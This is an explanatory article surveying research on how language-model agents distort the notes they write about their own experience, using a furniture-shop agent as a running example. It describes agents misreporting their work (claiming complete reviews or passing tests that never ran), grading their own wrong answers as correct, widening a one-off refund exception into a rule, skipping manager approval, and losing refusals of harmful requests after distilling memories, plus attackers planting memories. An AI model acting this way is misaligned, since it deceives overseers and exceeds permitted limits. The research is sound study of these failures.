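# How language-model agents distort the record of their own experience

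## How an agent writes and reads its own record

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as producing text. It can search the web, edit files, run code or answer customers. The model receives some input, picks an action, receives the result, and then picks the next action. Its choices depend on its weights and its context window. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay the same after release. The context window is the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time, such as instructions, recent messages and the results of earlier actions. When a session ends, its context disappears, and the next session starts with the same weights and no record of the earlier one.

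Developers work around this by letting the agent keep notes. Here, a note is any text that an agent writes about its experience and that a later session will read. It is much shorter than the experience log, the full record of what the agent saw and did and what people told it. The later session usually sees the note but not the log, so if the two differ, it acts on the note.

### The loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the cycle as two equations:

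$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The first equation contains the read step, when a session acts with earlier notes in view. The letter *t* counts steps. The input *x* is whatever has just arrived, such as a user's message or a tool's output. *M* is everything in memory at that point, and the function *R* selects the part relevant to the input. The agent's current goals are *g*. The policy *π* is the language model with the program around it, and *θ* stands for the model's weights. The policy outputs the action *a*.

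The second equation describes the write step, in which the agent turns experience into a note. The function *U* takes the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any signal *r* of how well things went (such as a test result or a customer's thanks), and produces the memory for the next step. Du stresses that *U* does more than append. In a well-designed system it also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

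The weights *θ* have no time index, so the agent can learn while working only through *M*. *U* is usually also a call to a language model, often the same one that did the work.

The two equations are coupled, because an agent's actions determine what it can write and its notes shape its next actions. Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a software interface always returns an error when it receives a certain parameter. The agent records this and avoids the call from then on, so it never gets a result that could contradict the note.

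### What agents write down

The simplest form of self-written memory is the reflection, a note that draws a lesson or a diagnosis from one or more episodes. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task, was told whether it had succeeded, and after a failure wrote a short account of what went wrong. The next attempt began with that account in the context. The agent kept only its last one to three reflections, and its weights did not change. It completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

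A reflection can improve an agent's performance and still be a poor account of what happened. In one example, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent went to desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp, and picked up the mug. It then moved to desk 2, where there was no lamp, declared that it had found one, and twice tried to use it without effect. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. It had again started with the mug, so the note about the lamp's location helped and the diagnosis did not. The agent never recorded the error visible in the log, which was seeing a lamp on desk 2 that was not there.

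Reflection also depends on having something to check against. The plain model solved 60% of 50 hard programming problems. It solved 68% with reflections based on test results, but only 52% when Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and kept the reflections.

A second early design has the agent reflect periodically on a stream of events, whether or not anything has failed. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled a simulated village with characters run by a language model. Each character had a "memory stream", a time-stamped list of observations such as who was reading what in the library. Retrieval ranked the entries by adding three scores, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

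- recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the character last retrieved the entry
- importance, a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when it creates the entry
- relevance, the similarity between the entry and the current situation

When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model read the last 100 entries, posed three questions about them, retrieved material on each, and wrote down insights with pointers to the supporting entries. Later reflections could build on earlier ones. In one case, reflections the model wrote about a simulated character, Klaus Mueller, changed his preference. He was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. With only raw observations in the stream, he chose a dormitory neighbour because the two met most often, though only in passing. When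 the stream also held reflections, including that he and Maria were both passionate about research, he chose Maria.

The third form is the extracted lesson. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents distilled each finished task into items with a title, a one-sentence description and advice, using different instructions for successes and failures. In one group of items, about finding user-specific information on a website, the early advice was to look for the right navigation links. Later advice was to recheck identifiers, and later still to compare what the agent had found with what the task asked for. A language model judged whether each task had succeeded. On the shopping tasks where the researchers compared its verdicts with the true outcomes, it was right 72.7% of the time.

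Lessons of this kind have largely replaced the raw episode, an unedited transcript of one task, because they improve performance more. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, one of the models Ouyang and colleagues tested succeeded 40.5% of the time with no memory, 42.1% with stored transcripts and 48.8% with extracted lessons.

The common arrangement by late 2026 is simpler than these early designs. The agent keeps a folder of text files and edits them itself. In the developer documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can view, create, change, rename and delete files in a directory. An automatic instruction tells it to check the directory before doing anything else, to record progress as it works, and to assume that its context could be lost at any moment. In the documentation's example, a user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. The model opens a file of guidelines,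 which say to address customers by their first name and use empathetic language, and offers to write a response that follows them once it has the details of the ticket. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses instruction files written by the user and an "auto memory" that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Claude reads both at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic describes them as context rather than enforced configuration. The Hermes agent from Nous Research likewise keeps one file about its work, limited to 2,200 characters, and one about its user, limited to 1,375, so it can't add much without cutting something else.

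Some systems also consolidate their records between sessions, which means they rewrite several episodes or older notes into a shorter text that replaces them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a scheduled process of this kind in May, called "dreaming". According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Dreams*, the process reads the existing notes and transcripts of past sessions, then produces a new set of notes with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. It leaves the old set unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

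These methods are in commercial use. In a statement that accompanied Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese online retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors from agents that distil lessons from every session. Several agents can share one memory store in this product, so one agent's mistaken note can reach the others. The product also keeps a history of changes that shows which agent and session a memory came from.

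### How a note can change values while the weights stay fixed

In Du's equations, the goals *g* are separate from memory, and the update function doesn't change them. A reader could easily conclude that notes affect how well an agent pursues its goals but don't change the goals themselves.

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent applies its values through its picture of the world, and that memory changes that picture. Most of what the agent learns, such as which folder the reports go in, will only make it more effective. But some beliefs change what a value covers. Herd imagines an agent that thinks about the word "people", concludes that it includes some animals or some AI systems, and stores the conclusion. The wording of its commitment to being helpful, harmless and honest towards people hasn't changed,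 but the commitment now leads to different choices. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

In such a case, the agent's effective values change. These are the priorities it shows in its choices when its memory is loaded, regardless of what its weights would produce without that memory. The natural comparison is the no-memory baseline, which is the same model doing the same task without notes.

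The way developers build these systems makes Herd's mechanism more plausible. In theory *g* and *M* are separate, but both reach the model as text in one context window. Ouyang and colleagues put retrieved lessons into the system instruction, the text in which a developer tells the model how to behave, and the Hermes agent's notes go there too. A remembered permission therefore appears beside the agent's actual permissions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists ways in which stored text acquires this sort of authority. For instance, a recorded preference can quietly fix the settings of a later action, and a summary written months ago can override new evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval.

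The strongest doubt comes from Noosphere89, a commenter on Herd's essay, who agreed that advanced agents will need memory but said that a model with frozen weights can learn after release only from its context, and that such learning is "way too weak to matter". If so, a folder of notes could hardly change an agent's values. The writer Gwern Branwen similarly commented that ChatGPT's memory seemed to consist of retrieved snippets plus a summary of the user, and that it "has not made a big impact".

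*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026) found that an agent's notes can preserve skills it has learned. The researchers left thirteen copies of one agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no task. Every hour, each agent lost its context and kept only its own files. The researchers then set goals and compared these agents with newcomers that had the same weights but empty files. Asked to get objects onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents managed 10.3 on average and the newcomers 3.5. The researchers also deleted specific notes to see how they affected performance. One agent had recorded that throwing a rock hard enough creates extra building blocks. After the researchers deleted every mention of this, it built two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other goals did not change. Another agent had written, wrongly, that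 it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers erased that belief from its files.

So notes alone can greatly change what an agent does. But Cloos and colleagues measured skills, and values may be harder to change. A model has no prior views about the rocks on an invented island, so a note about them conflicts with nothing it has learned. In contrast, developers train it at length to be honest and to respect its users' instructions, and a note telling it to stop would have to overcome that training. A note about who counts as a person, as in Herd's example, doesn't contradict the training and only changes where the value applies. If self-written notes do shift values, this looks like the easier route, so notes about permissions, exceptions and who is owed what would matter most. Herd offered only anecdotes that this happens and called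 for experiments.

### Four ways a note can depart from the log

A recording distortion is any difference, random or systematic, between the experience log and the note produced by the write step. An invented working day can illustrate the main kinds. An agent answers customers for a furniture shop and has been told to get a manager's approval for any refund above £100. By evening it has dealt with thirty people.

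An agent uses a quick routine to close people's cases. Twenty-six of them are satisfied, but four write back to complain that the agent closed their case without solving the problem. In its evening note, the agent writes that the routine worked well and leaves out the four complaints. This is selective keeping, in which only some kinds of episode enter memory. Every sentence in the note is true, but when the agent reads it in the next session, it will find no sign that the routine ever failed.

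At eleven that morning, the manager had let one £140 refund through without the usual approval because the customer was about to move abroad. The agent writes that refunds up to £150 need no approval. This is an over-broad lesson because it widens the scope of a real exception, meaning the set of situations in which a recorded preference, permission or procedure applies.

A confabulated memory is a note in which an agent sincerely records something that did not happen, and which a later session acts on as fact. For example, an agent drafts a message to a warehouse about a missing wardrobe but never sends it, then writes in its notes that the warehouse confirmed the loss. The next morning, a new session tells the customer about the confirmation and orders a replacement.

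The last kind, loss through rewriting, needs more than one round of writing. Du calls it summarization drift. A customer, Mr Osei, asked the shop to telephone only after six and never at his workplace. At noon the agent recorded the request in full. At five it condensed the day's notes, and the entry became "prefers evening calls". That night it merged its customer profiles, which left only "contact by phone". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the last omits both of Mr Osei's conditions. In Du's example, an instruction never to call a company's live database directly might survive the first round of compression but vanish by the third, after which the agent calls the database.

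Planted memories are a separate problem, in which an attacker gets false text into the store. Ding and colleagues point out that this text can lie unused until long after the attacker's session has ended. Deliberate deception is also separate, because an agent that writes a false note to mislead whoever reads it has not misrecorded its experience.

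## When recording errors push in one direction

An agent's notes can contain many errors and still be right on the whole. Suppose the furniture-shop agent forgets a few complaints one week and a few compliments the next. After several months, its notes will still give a fair picture of how well its routines work. If it forgets only complaints, the picture will be too favourable however long it works. Forgetting only complaints is a directional bias, meaning a recording distortion whose average over many episodes is not zero.

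### Bias and noise

Suppose an agent uses its notes to estimate something, such as how often a routine works. The error that each episode adds has an average part *β*, which is the same for all episodes, and a random part *ε*, which averages zero. After *n* episodes, the error in the estimate is

$$\beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i$$

If the random parts are independent and have standard deviation *σ*, their average over *n* episodes is typically about *σ*/√*n*. Recording a hundred times as many episodes cuts that average to a tenth but does not change *β*.

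Selective keeping gives the simplest example. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the probability that the agent records a success, and *b* the probability that it records a failure. A share *pa* of all episodes enters memory as successes and a share (1−*p*)*b* as failures, so the success rate in the notes settles at

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If a routine works half the time (*p* = 0.5), an agent that records 90% of successes and 30% of failures will record a success rate of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. An agent that records 60% of both omits just as many outcomes, but its recorded success rate centres on the true rate. The table gives the recorded success rate, plus or minus one standard error.

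| What the agent records | After 100 episodes | After 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of successes, 60% of failures | 0.50 ± 0.065 | 0.50 ± 0.0065 |
| 90% of successes, 30% of failures | 0.75 ± 0.056 | 0.75 ± 0.0056 |

Both agents keep about 60 notes per 100 episodes, so counting the notes would not reveal the bias. More experience only gives the biased agent stronger statistical grounds for confidence in the wrong number.

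The odds of success in the notes are the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*, which is 3 here, so a routine that works 20% of the time would appear to work 43% of the time. An agent that recorded only 9% of successes and 3% of failures would have the same bias, because the bias depends only on the ratio.

The same arithmetic applies to any feature of an episode that affects whether the agent records it. Suppose a manager grants half of an agent's requests for exceptions, and the agent records 90% of the approvals and 30% of the refusals. Its notes will contain three approvals for every refusal, and the agent could reasonably conclude from them in a later session that the manager is lenient about the rules.

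Noise still matters when the relevant episodes are rare. With only five notes, the standard error in the unbiased case is 0.22, almost as large as the bias in the example. An agent that has seen five exceptions could badly misjudge the rules by chance alone. But a hundred copies of that agent would err in different directions, while a hundred copies that all tend to forget refusals would mostly err towards leniency.

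A mistaken note doesn't by itself change an agent's effective values. For recording errors to push those values steadily in one direction, three conditions have to hold:

- The error depends on what happened in the episode. Losing one note in ten at random doesn't meet this condition, but losing mostly refusals does.
- A later session acts on the note.
- Later experience does not correct the error.

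Researchers have to check separately whether each kind of distortion depends on content. There is already some evidence on the more general questions of whether agents follow their memories and whether experience corrects them.

### Do agents act on what they remember?

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that stored raw episodes. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned the next few seconds of a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output closely resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following.

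The agents copied mistakes along with everything else. An agent that kept a fixed set of correct examples answered 17% of the hospital questions correctly, while one that also stored everything it did answered 13% correctly. For driving, the figures were 41% and 32%. When the agents stored only the runs that passed a comparison with the right answer, they scored 39% on the hospital questions and 51% on driving. On network attacks, storing everything made almost no difference.

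Xiong and colleagues also added random errors with a mean of zero to the driving agent's starting memory, and its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. Noise can make an agent perform worse without pushing it in any direction, so a fall in task success is weak evidence of directional bias.

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and all of them used raw episodes. Agents may treat condensed notes differently. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with both kinds of memory in four agent systems. When they swapped the raw episodes for irrelevant ones, performance fell sharply on most tasks. When they garbled the condensed notes or replaced them with unrelated text or strings of symbols, performance usually stayed about the same. One of the systems was ReasoningBank, which stores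 only extracted lessons. Its agents did worse on web tasks when the researchers removed the lessons, but hardly any worse when they replaced the lessons with meaningless characters. Larger models did better overall but were just as insensitive to the notes' content.

Distortions in an agent's notes matter most when the agent acts on what the notes say. Zhao and colleagues mainly measured task success, so they could have missed cases where a note changed how an agent did a task but not whether it succeeded. They also found that many of the condensed notes were too vague to guide anyone. An agent could easily act on a specific note, such as one saying that refunds up to £150 need no approval.

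Studies that measure particular choices find larger effects. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models memories about a user's private life and then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should choose the "comprehensive" validation setting, but the memory might lead it to choose "quick". The researchers built 105 such scenarios around traits such as impatience, thrift and comfort with risk. They measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with a run without these memories. Depending on the model, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories that reflected one of the traits.

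In the scenarios about impatience, Dabas and colleagues varied the share of biased memories while keeping the total number fixed. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of worsened settings jumped from 7% with no biased memories to 88% when a quarter were biased, then stayed level as the share increased. In GPT-5.4, it rose gradually to 31% when all the memories were biased. For a model that reacts like Gemini, a slight bias in what enters memory could have nearly the same effect as a large one.

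These memories also seem to work much like instructions. In Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal activity the researchers could inspect, the biased memories moved the model's internal state in the same direction as an explicit order to favour speed or save money. When the researchers pushed the state in the opposite direction, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases it had previously got wrong.

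But the benchmark is a worst case, because a language model wrote the memories and revised them over several rounds to make the effect as large as possible. When Dabas and colleagues paired the memories with tasks they weren't written for, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The memories also described a user, not the agent's own work. The evidence on lessons that agents write themselves is more modest but points the same way. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found that agents chose the worse of two tools 11.6% of the time after reading a lesson from a chance failure of the better one, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note.

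*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on priorities. Its agents managed a simulated hedge fund under instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favour companies with low emissions. Most of the models kept to profit for all 30 rounds. The models then took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had shifted towards low-emission companies under this pressure, with its transcript in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the shift, and most other models recovered only partly or inconsistently. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to maximising profit.

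A record of past choices can also override a stated priority in some models. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system instruction halfway through. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning continued with the old goal, while Sonnet with extended reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one. The records in this test were complete transcripts, and a short note may have much less influence.

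### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that, for any learner that repeats what has worked, underestimates of an option last longer than overestimates. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but will not jump on a cold one either. The learner stops choosing an option that looks worse than it is and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake, but it keeps choosing one that looks better than it is and so discovers the mistake.

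Suppose the furniture-shop agent refers a difficult case to the manager, who happens to be at lunch, and the customer complains about the wait. The agent records that referring cases upsets customers. From then on it handles difficult cases alone, so it never sees how quickly the manager usually replies. If the first referral had gone unusually well, the agent would have referred many more cases, and its notes would soon have included some ordinary delays. Du's example of the wrongly avoided parameter works the same way.

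A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner tries it twice. If the average is positive, it tries ten more times, and otherwise only once more. It then averages all the payoffs. Although the true value is 0, the expected average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

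The reason is that later trials dilute good luck more than bad luck. Suppose the first two payoffs average +1. Ten more trials, with an expected value of 0, bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single extra trial only brings it to −2/3. In general, with *k* first trials, *h* further trials after a positive average and *l* after a negative one, the expected error is

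$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

so it grows with the variability of the payoffs, *σ*.

This learner records every payoff correctly and weighs them all equally, yet its choices alone turn random luck into a bias in one direction. An agent whose write step makes only random errors could therefore also drift in one direction, because it keeps testing its favourable mistakes but not its unfavourable ones.

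The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling. Denrell also shows that learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule are right on average, although most of them still underestimate the option. Denrell and March found that the effect weakens when learning is slower or recall less reliable, because the learner tries rejected options again, but it also sticks with bad options for longer. Lasting notes may therefore strengthen the effect in agents. An agent with no memory would try the rejected option again in its next session, while one that has written itself a warning might not.

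Language models may be especially prone to this because they react strongly to what has just happened. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models playing repeated choice games matched a strategy of following the latest outcome in 78% to 91% of their decisions, showing a much stronger recency bias than people did. A single bad result could then be enough to end the trials. However, the models made these choices within one session and without notes.

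Experiments with people support the effect but suggest it depends on the setting. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had people draw balls from two identical bags after a misleading start that made one bag look better. The false impression lasted when a bad draw meant a loss, but not when a good draw meant a gain and a bad draw had no penalty. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people were slower to adapt when an option had improved than when one had got worse, even if they could see the results of the options they hadn't chosen. The gap between the two cases in how often people chose the better option was 12 percentage points with that information and 23 without it, so missing evidence explained only part of the gap.

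One bad experience could lead an agent to stop asking permission, checking results or telling users about mistakes. These behaviors matter for an agent's values, and they are vulnerable because their drawbacks are immediate and their benefits are less visible. This prediction comes from the theory, and none of these studies tested it on agents.

The asymmetry also has an exception, because using an option corrects an overly favourable belief only if the agent notices when things go wrong. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar, a task list and a mail service, then changed one detail of a service without telling them. In one case, they renamed the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". Agents that had used the old version kept writing "attendees". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no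 participants, and the agents told the user that everything had worked.

When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with experience of the current version and 23% with out-of-date experience. In tests where the agents needed their earlier work to complete the task, success with out-of-date experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Agents that checked what the service had stored after writing the old field or value corrected the problem in 94 of 97 runs, but most never checked. An over-broad permission could last in the same way if nobody objects when the agent uses it.

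### Separating the note from everything else

To show that the write step changes behaviour, an experimenter has to rule out other explanations. Perhaps the model would have made the same choice anyway, or the experience itself would have changed its mind without any note. Four comparisons help, each with the same model and the same task:

- *No memory.* The difference from this baseline is the total effect of having a note.
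- *The raw episode.* The later session reads the transcript instead of the note, so any difference comes from how the agent turned one into the other.
- *An irrelevant note.* This has the same format and a similar length but no bearing on the choice, and it accounts for the effect of having any text in memory.
- *A note from the opposite outcome.* The agent writes about the same task and the same actions, but the experimenter has changed success to failure or the reverse. The difference shows whether the outcome affected the advice.

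Comparing an agent that has memory only with one that has none can mislead. In the ReasoningBank test, replacing real lessons with meaningless characters preserved most of their benefit, so a researcher who had only removed the lessons would have credited their content with an effect that came mostly from something else. A long history can also change behaviour through its length alone, so *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared a history of dead-end searches with one of neutral documents from the same invented world. The dead ends still appeared to make some models less willing to change strategy.

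Nakayashiki's experiment combines most of these controls. In every session, the agent saw the complete record of how reliable the two tools had been and the result of the last run, and only the note differed. One further note ordered the agent to use the worse tool, with no reason given, to test whether a model would follow its memory at all. But each model read only its own lessons, so the design can't separate models that write misleading lessons from models that rely on them too readily. Having models read one another's notes would help.

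Researchers often save time by writing the agent's history themselves. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of doing this. When agents had done the earlier task themselves, they succeeded 46% of the time after the service changed. When the researchers wrote the earlier task for them, and included a step in which the agent checked the stored result, success rose to 88%. Agents given the written history had copied the habit of checking. After their first attempt, 84% of them looked at the result, compared with 30% of those working from their own experience. A study using only the written history would have measured about a fifth of the harm.

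That step accounted for most of the difference. Without it, agents with a hand-written history succeeded 58% of the time, much closer to the 46% they achieved with their own. Who appears to have done the earlier work may matter less. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* detected no effect on agents' willingness to change strategy when the researchers described that work as someone else's.

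Xu and colleagues compared transcripts, but the problem is likely to be at least as serious for notes. A careful researcher would probably record the furniture shop's £140 refund as a single exception, while the agent might turn it into a rule. Hand-written notes, which Dabas and colleagues used, are still useful for testing how a given memory affects a choice in the read step. But researchers who want to measure what goes wrong in the write step need to have the agent write the notes itself.

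## Keeping successes and leaving out failures

In the furniture-shop example, the agent recorded that its routine worked well and left out the four customers who complained. An agent can end up with a memory like this without deciding to hide a failure. It might grade a failed task as a success, store only tasks with good grades, describe its work as more complete than it was, or favour entries marked as successful when it searches its memory. Each of these raises the share of apparent successes in what the agent reads in later sessions.

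### Agents that grade their own work

Outside benchmarks, an agent usually has no correct answer to check its work against. Instead, a language model, often the same one that did the task, judges whether it went well, and the agent stores the verdict with the episode. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when these verdicts are too generous. They asked models factual questions and had them grade their own answers. They call the share of wrong answers that a model marks as correct its leniency, which was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. They did not establish the true answers in the same way for every model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

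In a one-off test, a generous grade does no further harm. In memory, it can lead to more errors:

1. The agent receives a task and retrieves similar past episodes, along with their grades.
2. It follows the examples marked as correct. If one of them is actually wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake.
3. It grades its new answer. Having accepted this kind of mistake before, it may well accept it again.
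4. The new episode enters memory as a success, so the next similar task has one more bad example to follow.

Asadolahi and colleagues describe this loop with a simple model. Let *p* be the share of episodes marked as correct that are actually wrong. The agent's error rate is

$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$$

where *e*₀ is the error rate when memory contains no such episodes and *κ* measures how much they hurt. Let *ℓ* be the leniency and *s* the share of right answers that the agent marks as correct. Among new episodes marked as correct, the share that are wrong is then

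$$\frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell + (1-e(p))\,s}$$

and *p* moves towards this value as the memory grows. The fraction has the same form as the retention formula in the previous section, except that failures now enter memory labelled as successes.

The researchers measured these quantities in an agent that answered 1,534 questions from the BIRD benchmark by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes. The measurements gave *e*₀ = 0.32, *κ* = 0.38, *ℓ* = 0.76 and *s* = 0.90. With a clean memory, the formula gives a wrong share of 28%. Those bad examples raise the error rate from 32% to 43%, which raises the wrong share to 39%, and after a few more rounds the wrong share settles at 45%. The wrong share in the agent's actual memory was 42%, closer to 45% than to the 28% predicted without this feedback.

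The estimate of *κ* may be too high. It comes from comparing the agent's error rate on questions for which it retrieved good examples (32%) with its error rate on questions for which all the examples were wrongly marked as correct (61%). But questions in the second group resemble earlier failures, and they may be hard for the same reason, such as a confusingly organised database. The relationship held within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, which removes only part of this problem.

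Changing the grades gives better evidence that they matter. Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the grade of any episode that failed one of three simple checks. The first caught queries that crashed, timed out or gave different results when run twice. The second caught queries that returned nothing when the question called for an answer. The third caught queries that searched for a name absent from the question, a sign that the agent had copied it from an old episode. About 90% of the episodes that failed a check were wrong, compared with 46% of all episodes. With the corrected grades, the agent answered 56.9% of questions correctly, compared with 54.0% with its own inflated grades and 52.4% with no memory.

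Regrading the answers with a stronger model helped much less than checking them against outside evidence. In the memory of factual answers, the correlation between stored grades and the truth was 0.22. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, averaging the verdicts of three models to 0.27, and using a checker that looked up outside evidence to 0.81. The stronger models tended to make the same mistakes as the original grader, so they often approved the answers that most needed correcting.

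### How grades affect what an agent reads

Some systems use grades to choose which memories to retrieve. In one common method, an episode with grade *Q* gets a weight of *e*^(*Q*/*T*), where a smaller *T* favours high grades more strongly. Suppose a memory holds 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, with *T* = 0.5. The wrong answers make up about 3% of what the agent retrieves if the grades are accurate, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, but 20% if the agent has given every answer a 1.

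Grades can matter even if they don't affect retrieval. The BIRD agent chose episodes only by their similarity to the new question, but it saw each one's grade, and a wrong answer marked as correct looked like an example to follow. If a system stores only successes, the failures it recognises never reach a later session, and the only mistakes left in its memory are those the grader missed. An agent like Reflexion does the opposite and writes a note only after it fails.

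### What agents leave out of their reports

The most detailed measurements of what agents leave out come from reports written for users, so they are only indirect evidence about the notes agents write for themselves. A model may learn in training that people prefer reports that sound complete, and this could affect its private notes less. But the same model writes both the reports and the notes, often at the end of the same session, and one text can serve as both.

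Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. Although every set fit in the models' context windows, the agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed that the review was complete and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. The share that misled the reader in either way ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

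The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. If such a claim went into a note, a later session would have little reason to open the unread files. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. The study's results therefore probably overstate how often agents make such claims in everyday work.

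*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with logs from 5,115 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of the omission is ordinary brevity, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Any bias toward leaving out more when the work had gone badly was small. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

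One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files without running them. Another reported a new pull request, a proposal to merge code into a project, but the log contained no such step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether the logs supported 99 claims that simple matching could not settle. The model accepted 67% of them, while a person checking the same claims accepted 36%. This suggests that a model can accept too many claims even when it is given the log.

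The same study found that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work. If an agent's notes had this tendency, the next session would read that the plan had gone as intended. But part of this result follows from how the study measured resemblance. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score can show a closer match to the plan only when the agent has departed from it.

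Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also analysed 339 such claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected, and found that 69% overstated how much the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project. The share of overstatements among all such claims is probably lower than 69%, because users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than an achievement the agent forgot to mention.

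At least one of these errors reached a lasting record. An agent added four items to a list of six and reported 14 pending tasks instead of ten. The wrong number was also in STATE.md, a file kept with the project, and the agent corrected it only after the user asked how six had become 14.

### Memories of success and the willingness to refuse

Wrong grades and incomplete reports make an agent less accurate, but they don't show that its values have changed. Two groups have tested for such a change more directly by giving agents a memory of past work and then asking them to do something harmful.

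In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B through a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and had it distil strategies from its attempts. They then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests with no memory and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests. These results come from one model, and the researchers compared the strategies only with an empty memory.

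They also simulated a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B for 100 rounds, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The agent wrote this memory itself, which makes the case unusually similar to the furniture shop. But we can't tell from one simulated history how often this happens.

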